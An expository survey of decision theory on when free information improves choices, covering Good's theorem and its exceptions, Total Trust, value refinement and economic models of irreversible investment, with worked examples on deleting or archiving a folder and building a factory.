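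An agent can sometimes prevent a bad change of belief instead of only correcting for it. Maher proves that, other things being equal, an agent never gains in expectation by choosing a change that violates Reflection over one that satisfies it. But other things may not be equal if, for example, the only way to learn anything about the coin is to talk to Persi. Suppose the bookmaker still pays $1 for a correct call and takes $2 for a wrong one. Maher puts the chance that Persi's report is correct at 0.9, so the conversation is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. The agent should talk to him, even though it will end up more certain than it now thinks it should be.

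## Theorems on when information improves a decision

Talking to Persi is worth $0.70 because the agent can make its call after hearing him. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that if an agent can make an observation for free before it chooses, then choosing afterwards has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now.

Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had criticized the theory that probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis. Ayer pointed out that, on this theory, a probability based only on who is riding a horse is as correct, relative to its evidence, as one based on everything the bettor knows. Yet she would rather bet using the second. Good explained this preference by arguing that more evidence leads to better choices. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea further back. Frank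 Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved an analogous result in a note that Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

### The proof and its assumptions

Let E stand for a possible result of the observation, and let V(a | E) be the expected utility of an act a once the agent has conditionalized on E. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all the results:

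value of choosing now = max over a of [ sum over E of P(E) × V(a | E) ].

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result:

value of looking first = sum over E of [ P(E) × max over a of V(a | E) ].

Let a* be the best act now. If the agent looks first, it can still choose a* afterwards, so whatever the result, the best act at that point is worth at least as much as a*. Since this holds for every result, looking first is worth at least as much on average as choosing a* now. It is worth more if some possible result would make another act better than a*.

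Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing a tax regime to maximize total income. If it can give each state the regime that produces the most income there, it will do at least as well as with any single national regime.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent maximizes expected utility, both now and after looking.
- Exactly one of the possible results will arrive, and the agent will conditionalize on that result and nothing else.
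- Looking costs no money, time or opportunities, and does not change what the outcomes are worth.
- Looking does not affect the facts on which the outcomes depend.

Good's theorem requires that learning the information not change the value of the outcomes. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* illustrates why with an example adapted from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, in which a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. She could look up the villain before choosing, but that would spoil the novel, so she is right not to.

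Even when all the assumptions hold, the gain is only an expected one. A reliable tip can still be wrong on the day.

### Waiting for the owner's reply

In the folder example, looking requires waiting a day, which lowers the payoff by 1. The agent should therefore wait only if the value of the information is greater than 1.

Suppose first that the owner's reply is always right. The agent will archive the folder if somebody needs it, with a payoff of 6, and delete it if nobody does, with a payoff of 10. At a credence of 0.2 that somebody needs it, waiting for the reply is worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2, or 8.2 after subtracting 1 for the delay. Deleting now is worth −12 and archiving now is worth 6, so the agent should wait. The information is worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2 before the delay is subtracted.

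If p is the probability that somebody needs the folder, deleting now is worth 10 − 110p, archiving is worth 6, and waiting for a fully reliable reply is worth 9 − 4p. Deleting is best if p is below about 0.94 percent, archiving is best if p is above 75 percent, and waiting is best in between. Outside that middle range, the reply is too unlikely to change the agent's choice to justify a day's delay.

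The reply in the original example is right only 90 percent of the time. Of 1,000 such folders, the agent would archive the 260 whose owners replied "needed" and delete the other 740, including 20 that somebody needs. The average value is (260 × 6 + 720 × 10 − 20 × 100) / 1,000 = 6.76, or 5.76 after subtracting 1 for the delay. Archiving at once is worth 6, so the agent should not wait.

| Probability of need | Delete now | Archive now | Wait for a fully reliable reply | Wait for a 90% reliable reply |
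|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **9.45** | 6 | 8.98 | 8.53 |
| 10% | −1 | 6 | **8.60** | 7.18 |
| 20% | −12 | 6 | **8.20** | 5.76 |
| 80% | −78 | **6** | 5.80 | 5.00 |

If the only available reply is the one that is right 90 percent of the time, waiting is best when the probability of need is between about 1.5 and 18.3 percent. The agent's credence is 20 percent, just above this range, so the reply would have to be right about 91 percent of the time to justify the delay.

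Information can also change an agent's credence a great deal and still have no value for its decision. If the reply were right 85 percent of the time, "not needed" would lower the agent's credence from 20 percent to 4.2 percent. But deleting is better than archiving only when the credence is below 3.6 percent, so the agent would archive the folder whatever the owner wrote. With a starting credence of 20 percent, a reply that is right less than about 87 percent of the time has no value for this decision.

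### When one source is more informative than another

The 90 percent reply cannot be worth more than the fully reliable one in any decision. An agent with the fully reliable reply could reproduce the 90 percent reply by reversing its own at random 10 percent of the time, so it could achieve anything the 90 percent reply would allow.

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell developed a general way to compare sources of information. One source is more informative than another if one can reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first's signals, without consulting the facts again. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every agent would do at least as well with the first source, whatever its prior and options.

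Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. Suppose a colleague always says "needed" if somebody needs the folder, but also says it about 30 percent of the folders that nobody needs. Across all folders, the colleague is right 76 percent of the time and the owner 90 percent. But when the colleague says "not needed", the agent can delete the folder without risk. Before subtracting any loss from delay, consulting the colleague is worth 0.56 × 10 + 0.44 × 6 = 8.24, and consulting the owner is worth 6.76.

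The owner is the better source for a different decision, in which the agent guesses whether anybody needs the folder, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. With the owner's reply, the agent expects to win 0.8. The colleague's answer doesn't help, because probably nobody needs the folder even if the colleague says "needed". The agent would guess "not needed" either way and expect to win 0.6. A source's usefulness therefore depends on which errors do the most harm, as well as on how often the source is right.

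### Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes

Most people would rather have $1 million for sure than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. This is the Allais paradox. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't have both preferences, because the first choice is the second with an 89 percent chance of $1 million added to each option.

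Some philosophers think these preferences are reasonable. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows them. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability.

Such an agent can have a reason to avoid free information. Suppose the owner's reply costs nothing, arrives at once and is right 94 percent of the time. If the agent reads it and then deletes the folder after "not needed", there is a 1.2 percent chance of −100, a 23.6 percent chance of 6 and a 75.2 percent chance of 10. The agent values this at

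−100 + 0.988² × 106 + 0.752² × 4 = 5.73,

which is less than the 6 it gets from archiving now. It might hope to read the reply and archive the folder anyway. But after "not needed", it will value deletion at −100 + 0.9843² × 110 = 6.57, so it will delete. By its present standards, it would do better not to read the reply.

The proof fails here because the agent cares about how outcomes are spread across the possible replies, as well as the outcome after each one. Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that dislikes inequality. Such a government might reject a scheme that gives each state its own best tax regime, because the scheme ignores inequality between states. The economist Peter Wakker had already argued more generally in 1988 that departing from expected utility in this way leads to an aversion to information.

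One reply is that such an agent can be exploited, since it would pay up to 0.27 to stop a free message from arriving. Ahmed and Salow collect several answers. There may be nobody able to take the payment. And the agent isn't giving up a better option that was really available, because it knew it would not archive the folder after reading "not needed". They also point out that expected utility can't be defended by insisting that free evidence is always welcome, since people who reject expected utility out of caution have a reason to doubt this, namely that a little evidence can move a credence away from the truth as well as toward it.

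The conflict also depends on the agent being unable to stick to a plan. If it could read the reply and still archive the folder as it now intends, reading would do no harm.

### Imprecise credences

An agent with little evidence might have a set of credences in a claim instead of a single number. New evidence can then make its opinions less definite. *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* (Molinari 2024) describes a case with a fair coin and a claim whose probability the agent can only narrow to 0.4 or 0.6. Someone who knows whether the claim is true writes the true answer on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side, tosses the coin, and shows the agent the answer that lands face up.

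Before seeing the answer, the agent has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. A "yes" means that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so the agent's credence in heads becomes its credence in the claim, which is 0.4 or 0.6. After a "no", its credence in heads becomes one minus its credence in the claim, so it is again 0.4 or 0.6.

Suppose the agent can buy a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Before looking, the agent values this offer at 5 cents. If it follows a cautious rule that judges each bet by the least favorable of its credences, then after looking it will value the offer at −5 cents and turn it down, whichever answer it sees. So it should expect the free evidence to cost it 5 cents.

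Bradley and Steele asked in 2016 whether free evidence can be bad for agents with imprecise credences. Ahmed and Salow note that the answer depends on the agent's decision rule. Many rules conflict with Good's theorem for the same reason that risk-weighted utility does, while others may allow a weaker version of it. The exception to the theorem therefore comes from combining imprecise credences with a cautious rule, so someone who wants to keep the theorem could give up either.

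### Evidence the agent may misread

An agent can also lose by treating evidence as more reliable than it is. Suppose the reply is free and right 85 percent of the time, but the agent assumes it is always right. The agent will delete the folder after a reply of "not needed", so its expected value from reading the reply is 5.54, less than the 6 it would get by archiving at once. An agent that knew how reliable the reply was would archive the folder even after "not needed" and lose nothing. The economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that failings such as forgetfulness and wishful thinking can keep Good's theorem from holding in a similar way.

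Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for an agent without such flaws. They adapt an example from Timothy Williamson, in which an agent glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions. The agent can reliably tell where the hand is only to within one position, so if the hand is at 53, it learns that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54. It considers these equally likely, and two of the three are even, so its credence that the position is even is 2/3, although the position is odd. Likewise, if the hand is at an even position, the agent will think the position is probably odd.

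Before the agent looks, somebody offers it two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is odd and the other pays $1 if it is even. The agent has a credence of 0.5 in each, so without looking it would buy neither. If it looks, it will buy exactly one, and it will always be the losing one. The agent knows all this beforehand, so it should not look.

The possible observations overlap here, which breaks the assumption that exactly one of them will be true. When the hand is at 53, "the hand is at 52, 53 or 54" and "the hand is at 51, 52 or 53" are both true. The agent learns the first but doesn't know that this is all it has learned. If it did, it could work out that the hand is at 53.

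One could object that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is debatable, and that Good's theorem is less obvious than it looks if it depends on this assumption. One could also object that an agent cannot act on a credence it doesn't know it has. They answer with an ancient example of a dog that smells no prey on two of three paths and sets off down the third, acting rationally on a belief it doesn't know it has.

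A more damaging objection is that a glance would make the agent most confident of the true position, which is the middle one. With a credence of 0.8 in that position and 0.1 in each neighbor, it would buy the winning ticket. Ahmed and Salow accept this but show that, at a suitable ticket price, the problem returns whenever the agent's credence in each neighbor is above 0.25. So the exception requires an agent whose perception is limited in quite a specific way. Their example is someone who has to guess the position many times, is right one time in three and is never off by more than one position.

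They propose replacing Good's advice with Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent makes its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent can do this without learning the answer. For example, it could program a machine to detect the hand's position and buy the right ticket, or tell the storage system to delete the folder only if no scheduled script uses it. The proof, which is even shorter than Good's, is that the available plans include doing the same thing whatever the answer, so the best plan is at least as good as the best single act by any standard the agent uses. Looking first is good advice when it is a way of carrying out the best plan, but it isn't one in the cases of the clock and the cautious folder agent.

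### Predictors and rivals

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. Schwarz adds an offer to look inside the closed box before choosing. The predictor knew about this offer and took it into account.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by its expected outcome given that the agent chooses it. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only the closed box without looking inside is worth $990,000. An agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, because the second box adds $1,000. Looking is therefore evidence that the closed box is empty, and is worth only 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. By this standard, the agent should refuse to look, even though looking cannot change what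 is in the box.

The usual alternative is causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause. A causal agent takes both boxes anyway, so it loses nothing by looking. But Schwarz gives an example in which free information is bad for a causal agent too. A predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to check whether it is raining, and $2 in a white box if she did not. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't check, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it does check, it will become confident that she predicted the check and take the black box, which by its estimate before checking is worth only 50 cents.

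The agent changes its mind because it learns that it looked, not because of the weather, and Good's calculation doesn't account for the effect of learning this. A defender of the theorem can say that it still applies when the agent learns only the answer to the question, but Schwarz thinks that in realistic cases an agent always learns something more.

Rivals who can see the agent learning do not need to predict anything. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that other people's reactions to someone's learning can leave people worse off. For example, suppose two farmers have one field each and know that one of the fields will flood, with each equally likely to be the one. The other field's harvest will be worth 100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what he receives. If they agree to share the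 harvest equally, each has a utility of √50, or about 7.1. If they don't, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5.

Now suppose one farmer openly gets a perfect flood forecast before signing. The other will realize that the first farmer would sign only if his own field were going to flood, and will refuse. The free forecast lowers the first farmer's expected utility from 7.1 to 5, but only because the other farmer reacts to it. If he could get it secretly, the other would still be willing to sign, and he would share when his field was going to flood and keep his whole harvest when it wasn't, for an expected utility of about 8.5.

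### Letting another's opinions decide

Good's theorem assumes that the agent will know what its evidence is. Dorst drops that assumption in *Evidence* and asks when free evidence is still worth using. He sets aside the costs of getting the evidence, the risk of misusing it and any effect it has on the agent's values. The question is then whether the agent should expect the choice its evidence supports to be at least as good as any choice it could make now.

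Dorst and colleagues proved that an agent has Total Trust in a source of opinions if and only if, for every possible set of options, letting the source decide looks at least as good to the agent as choosing for itself. The result applies to any source, including the agent's later self.

The colleague whose credence of 0.6 would move the agent only to 0.5 shows why a failure of trust leads to bad decisions. Suppose the choice is between 0.55 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if somebody needs the folder. With a credence of 0.6, the colleague would choose the ticket. Given that credence, the agent values the ticket at only 0.5, so it would rather take the certain payment than leave the choice to the colleague. The same construction works for any failure of Total Trust.

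The other half of the proof starts with an agent that totally trusts the source. Let S be the payoff from letting the source decide. A source that is unsure of its own opinions is also unsure what it will choose, so it might think that always taking some particular option would be better than S. Take the option and the state of opinion for which this advantage is largest, and call the advantage t. Whenever the source thinks the option is better than S by at least t, it must choose that option itself, because otherwise it would see an even larger advantage in whatever it did choose. But if it chooses the option, S pays the same as the option and the real advantage is zero. Given that the source's estimate is at least t, the agent's estimate would then be zero, which violates Total Trust. So the source never expects any fixed option to beat S, and an agent that totally trusts it cannot expect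 this either. (The full proof also deals with ties.)

The theorem holds only if the agent trusts the source's estimates of every quantity, not just its credences in claims. Dorst had conjectured that trusting a source's credences, including its conditional ones, would be enough. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possible situations, in which a bet pays 29, −3 or −13. The source will want to take the bet in all three situations. The agent gives the situations probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so it expects to lose 0.26 on the bet. It therefore should not let the source decide whether to bet, even though it trusts the source about every claim.

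Total Trust also explains why some agents that don't know their own evidence can still rely on it. Zollman and Dorst's coin agent totally trusts its later self, so it should welcome the evidence. The agent looking at the clock doesn't totally trust its later self, because if it learned that its later credence that the position is even would be at least 2/3, it should conclude that the position is odd. Both agents receive overlapping evidence, but only the clock agent expects to be misled by it.

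Total Trust can also be described in terms of accuracy rather than decisions. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives a new proof that an agent totally trusts a source exactly when it expects the source to be at least as accurate as itself on every measure of accuracy that gives an agent no reason to misstate its credences.

### Refining one's values

All these results take the agent's values as fixed. London and Mohseni consider an agent that has not fully worked out what it wants. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and at first think they can only divide it or fight over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes he mainly wants the seeds and the baker realizes she mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

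In their model, refining an act means distinguishing two ways of carrying it out. Let u1 and u2 be the values the agent would put on these after reflection, and let q be the probability of carrying out the act in the first way. The agent doesn't yet know these numbers, but London and Mohseni require its present valuation to satisfy a reflection principle:

U(act) = the expected value of q × u1 + (1 − q) × u2.

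This is the martingale property applied to values instead of credences, so it excludes someone who expects to be talked into liking the act.

London and Mohseni prove that if the act is currently the best available and u1 and u2 might differ, then refining it for free has a strictly positive expected value. This is because the larger of two different numbers is greater than any weighted average of them in which both weights are positive. Suppose the folder agent could archive to a faster local server or a more secure outside service, but has not considered whether speed or security matters more. It thinks that one option will turn out to be worth 8 and the other 4, and that it would now be equally likely to use either, so archiving is worth 6. After reflection it can choose the option worth 8, so it gains 2.

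This guarantee is stronger than Good's, in which information might be worth nothing, but it relies on a stronger assumption. The agent must be able to choose between the two versions after reflection, and without reflection it must run some risk of ending up with the worse one. If the folder agent would pick the better service anyway when archiving, archiving would already be worth nearly 8 and reflection would add almost nothing. Much of the gain comes from the agent's finer control over its actions, not just from knowing what it values.

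Reflection can also resolve a conflict between two values, without the agent having to decide how much each one matters, if it reveals a version of an act that is better by both. London and Mohseni show that finding such a version has a positive probability unless the agent has already ruled it out. In a simple bargaining model, they show that both parties expect to gain if they might turn out to value different parts of what they are dividing.

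They also claim an expected gain in games that begin as zero-sum, where the information guarantee can fail because opponents react. The gain is in the two players' combined payoff in the best equilibrium, so the player who reflects may not benefit. The proof assumes that when a refinement is better than expected for one player, it does not tend to be worse than expected for the other. The result does not cover chess or poker, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

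Reflection usually takes time. If the time for each refinement is worth the same amount, and each is expected to add less than the one before, the agent should continue as long as the next refinement is expected to add at least as much as the time is worth. If that time is worth 1, the folder agent should make a refinement expected to add 2, but not a further one expected to add 0.5.

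## Economic models of waiting before an irreversible choice

Good's theorem assumes that an agent can still choose any of its present options after it gathers more information. Economists have studied choices that remove some of those options. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore, when people would learn more about its value over time. They showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which replaces each uncertain benefit with its expected value, favors development too strongly. The analysis should count the loss of a later, better-informed decision as an additional cost of the irreversible choice.

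Arrow and Fisher called this charge quasi-option value, because economists already used "option value" for an amount that depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for an agent that cares only about expected returns. Arrow and Fisher accepted that the idea also applies outside environmental economics, as *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes.

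### Quasi-option value in two periods

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses a model with two periods. In the first period, the agent either develops the land or preserves it. Developed land stays developed, but an agent that preserves the land can choose again in the second period, once it knows the facts. Let x be the second-period choice, θ the unknown facts and u(x, θ) the resulting payoff for an agent that has preserved the land. Then

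quasi-option value = E[ max over x of u(x, θ) ] − max over x of E[ u(x, θ) ],

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the agent expects if it will choose after learning θ, and the second is what it expects if it must choose on today's information. The difference is never negative, for the same reason that free information never hurts in Good's proof. It is zero if one choice would be best whatever the agent learned.

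In Traeger's first example, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 2 or 0. The expected profit is zero, so ordinary analysis gives no reason to prefer going ahead over dropping the project. An agent that waits to learn the project's value can go ahead only if it is 2, which gives a 50% chance of a profit of 1. Without discounting, the quasi-option value is therefore 0.5, and the agent should wait.

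### The factory

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) popularized a related approach, which treats an opportunity to invest like a financial option. The holder of an option has the right to buy something at a set price but is not obliged to.

In the book's best-known example, a firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will change to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, so an income of 100 a year starting next year is worth 1,000 today. Building now is therefore worth

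−1,600 + 200 + 0.5 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 600.

If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price rises. The factory will then be worth 3,300, including that year's sale, so waiting is worth

0.5 × (3,300 − 1,600) / 1.1 = 773.

The firm should wait, even though building now has a positive expected value. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) also considers a firm that can build next year but will learn nothing in the meantime.

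| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Build now | 600 |
| Build next year whatever the price | 545 |
| Wait, and build only if the price rises | 773 |
| Never build | 0 |

The quasi-option value is the difference in value between the two plans that involve waiting, which is 227 when calculated from unrounded figures. All of it comes from not building if next year's price is 100. There is a 50 percent chance of that price, and building in that case would lose the firm 500, or 455 in today's money.

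Waiting also costs the firm 55, because it gives up this year's sale of 200 but saves 145 by paying for the factory a year later. The net gain from waiting is therefore 227 − 55, or about 173, which is the Dixit-Pindyck option value.

The value of information is also 173 here, because a firm that expected to learn nothing would build now and get 600. Quasi-option value is larger because it measures what learning is worth to a firm that has already decided to wait. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) showed that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision but bounded below by it. The 2015 paper disputes this bound, but it measures the value of information relative to a firm that must build now or never. If that firm could also build next year without learning anything, quasi-option value would never be smaller than the value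 of information.

### Applying the charge

A firm could easily misapply the charge by subtracting the quasi-option value of 227 from the 600 it expects from building now. That would leave 373, so it would build. Traeger shows that it should build now only if the expected profit exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the value of being able to build later without learning anything. The second value is 545 here, so the sum is about 773 and the firm should wait. Equivalently, building now is worth only 55 more than planning to build next year without learning anything, which is less than the charge of 227.

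Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value were equivalent. After other economists found an error in his argument, he conceded that the two values coincide only in special cases. The 2015 paper recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value, partly because quasi-option value excludes what the firm could earn this year. If a widget sold for 400 this year and next year's prices were unchanged, building now would be worth 800 and waiting would still be worth 773. The firm should then build at once, even though the quasi-option value would still be 227.

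Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is the simpler guide to a decision, but thinks quasi-option value helps explain the decision because it separates the benefit of learning from the loss caused by waiting. An agent that can calculate the value of each plan needs neither quantity to choose.

### What makes waiting worth less

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, analyzes the same factory at half the scale and varies the numbers. At the scale used here, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than about 1,283, or if the price has more than an 88 percent chance of rising. At a cost of 1,000, the firm would build next year even at the lower price, so it would gain nothing from learning the price first, and waiting would reduce the project's value from 1,200 to 1,091.

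A larger possible price rise does not make waiting more attractive. If the higher price were 400 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,100 and waiting 1,273, so the gain from waiting would still be 173. Waiting is valuable because it lets the firm avoid building if the price falls, while the firm benefits from a price rise whether it waits or builds now.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Pindyck notes that a steel plant is useful only for making steel, so its resale value falls when demand for steel falls. Even new trucks and computers resell for well below their purchase price. If the firm could sell its factory next year for more than about 1,480, it should build now and sell the factory if the price of its product fell.

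Some opportunities also expire. If the firm's patent or lease is about to run out, its choice is between 600 and nothing, so it should build. A rival can have a similar effect. If the market has room for only one factory and there is more than a 22 percent chance that a rival will build first, waiting is worth less than 600.

Discounting reduces the value of waiting in Traeger's second example, in which the project costs 1 and will be worth 4 or 0 with equal probability. Acting now has an expected profit of 1. An agent that waits makes a profit of 3 half the time, which is worth 1.5β today, where β is the present value of receiving 1 in the next period. Waiting is better only if β is greater than 2/3, so a sufficiently impatient agent should act now.

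A higher interest rate does not always favor acting, however. Pindyck presents a model by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel in which a firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time for a project whose value V keeps changing at random. The firm should invest when V reaches

V* = I × b / (b − 1), where b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² ).

Here r is the interest rate, σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, and δ is the annual cost of delay as a share of the project's value. The formula gives these thresholds:

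| Interest rate (r) | Delay cost (δ) | Yearly fluctuation (σ) | Invest when the project is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.0 times its cost |
| 4% | 4% | 30% | 2.8 times its cost |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 1.4 times its cost |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 2.8 times its cost |

Doubling only the interest rate raises the threshold, because the firm saves more by paying later but loses the same share of the project's value each year by waiting. In Traeger's example, by contrast, heavier discounting shrinks the whole profit from waiting. Doubling the yearly cost of delay lowers the threshold, and Pindyck notes that this cost can include losses from competitors entering the market.

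Greater uncertainty makes an investment opportunity more valuable but also makes a firm slower to use it. Pindyck suggests that this explains why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for land with oil under it while spending less on developing it. Oil prices had fallen but had also become harder to predict.

### Epstein's condition

The factory is an all-or-nothing choice. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) confirms that for such choices, the prospect of better information never makes the irreversible act more attractive. But many choices are a matter of degree, such as how much land to pave or how much of one's savings to spend, and for these the prospect of better information can make the irreversible act more attractive.

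Epstein's condition concerns how the benefit of keeping one more unit for later varies with the credences the agent will have when it chooses again. If the benefit is a convex function of those credences, meaning that it curves upward, a more informative source leads the agent to keep more. If the function is concave, the agent keeps less. If it is neither, the effect depends on the source. This is because better information spreads out the agent's later credences without changing their average, and spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average output.

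In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to turn into highway. An extra acre of farmland is worth keeping only if she later learns that farms are more valuable, and otherwise she can still pave it. The benefit of keeping the acre is zero over one range of her later credences and rises over the rest, so it is convex. The planner should therefore pave less now if she expects to learn more.

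Saving works differently. Suppose a person has 100 to spend over three periods. Money saved in the first period earns nothing, but money invested in the second will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. She may or may not learn which before she invests. Information would give her a reason to save more, because she could use her savings better, but also a reason to spend more now, because she would be better off later.

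Epstein shows that which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes gambles over a given share of her wealth. If it is 0.5, the prospect of learning raises her first-period saving from 71.9 to 73.8. If it is 2, the same prospect lowers her saving from 71.1 to 70.3, so she irreversibly spends more because she expects to know more later. If it is 1, the prospect of learning doesn't change how much she saves.

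Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar limit for a good whose consumption may cause harm later. They showed that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if the consumer's prudence, a measure of how strongly uncertainty encourages saving, is more than twice her absolute risk aversion. If her relative risk aversion is constant, it must again be below 1.

Economists disagree about how common these exceptions are. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that only a restricted class of preferences leads to greater caution for every possible signal. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails for people unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The advice to wait still holds in the factory case, where the choice is all-or-nothing and the firm only wants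 to maximize expected profit.

### When waiting is irreversible too

In Arrow and Fisher's model, land stays wild if nobody develops it, so waiting preserves both options. Waiting does not do this for pollution, and *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) contrasts two reasons for caution that favor opposite policies. A society that expects to learn more might emit less today to avoid lasting damage, or spend less on pollution controls to avoid buying equipment that turns out to be useless.

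For example, suppose a regulator can require a factory to install a filter that costs 70 and has no resale value. There is a 20 percent chance that the pollutant is harmful, and the regulator will find out next year. If it is harmful, this year's emissions will do lasting damage, and the filter will be worth installing next year to prevent more. If this year's damage would be 200, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (200 + 70) = 54, which is less than the 70 it costs to require the filter now, so the regulator should wait. If the damage would be 400, the expected cost of waiting is 94, so the regulator should require the filter now.

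More generally, if p is the probability of harm, d the damage done while waiting and K the cost of the filter, waiting is better when

p × d < (1 − p) × K.

The left side is the expected damage from waiting, and the right side is the expected waste from acting. The folder agent would face the same kind of comparison if the disk might fill up overnight and the system might lose incoming files. Leaving the folder alone would then not automatically be the cautious choice.

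*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that in climate policy, waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate responds slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favor acting early. It reports that with realistic numbers, the irreversibility of emissions usually outweighs the case for waiting, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon.

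### Learning by acting in stages

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this independent learning. If an agent can learn only by acting, waiting delays any benefits of acting and teaches it nothing.

Suppose the widget firm can learn next year's price only by selling widgets. Waiting is then worth at most 545, less than the 600 from building now. But the firm might do better by spending 160 on a pilot plant a tenth of the size. The pilot is worth 60, a tenth of 600, and its sales reveal the price in time for the firm to decide whether to build the other nine-tenths, an option worth 0.9 × 773 = 695. The total, 755, is more than the firm would get from building the full plant now or from waiting, even if building on a small scale adds 100 to the pilot's cost. If anyone could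 observe the price for free, however, waiting would be worth 773, more than starting with the pilot.

In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (2024), Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues study a more general case in which an investor learns faster the more it has invested. They show that the best strategy is to invest gradually under some conditions on how the speed of learning depends on investment. *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (2025) considers an investor who receives a batch of new observations immediately after each partial investment.

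Acting in stages can help even if acting reveals nothing. Epstein describes a firm that can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one, and shows that the firm should place a smaller early order if it expects better information. Suppose the firm will need 10 machines if demand is low and 20 if demand is high, with equal probability. Each machine it needs is worth 200, and extra machines are worth nothing. Machines cost 100 now or 130 after the firm learns the demand.

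| Ordered now | Ordered later | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 1,000 |
| None | 10 or 20 | 1,050 |
| 10 | None or 10 | 1,350 |

The firm will need the first 10 machines whatever it learns, so delaying that order only raises the price. It has a 50 percent chance of needing the other 10, so it should wait to order them, because paying 130 half the time is cheaper than paying 100 every time. An agent that can divide a choice this way should act now on the parts it would choose under every likely answer, and leave the rest until it knows more.

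Majd and Pindyck model projects that take time to build and let the firm decide on its spending as construction proceeds. They find that uncertainty discourages investment even more in this setting, so being able to stop partway does not mean that a firm should start sooner. They also find that a firm that looks only at expected profit could invest far too much.

### When a hedge is better

A hedge can also be better than acting or waiting. In the folder example, archiving is best when the owner's reply is right only 90 percent of the time. A fully reliable reply would make waiting worth 8.2, compared with 6 for archiving. But suppose the archive refunded 3 of its fee of 4 if the agent deleted the folder later. The agent could archive the folder today, which frees the space, and delete it tomorrow if the owner said nobody needed it. Archiving would then be worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, making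 it the best option again. At this credence, any refund above 2.75 is enough. If the agent can undo a hedge with little loss, it can avoid the delay cost and still use the information when it arrives.

The widget firm could do something similar by renting a factory for a year. At a rent of 150, it would make 50 this year and could still decide next year whether to build, so the plan would be worth 823.

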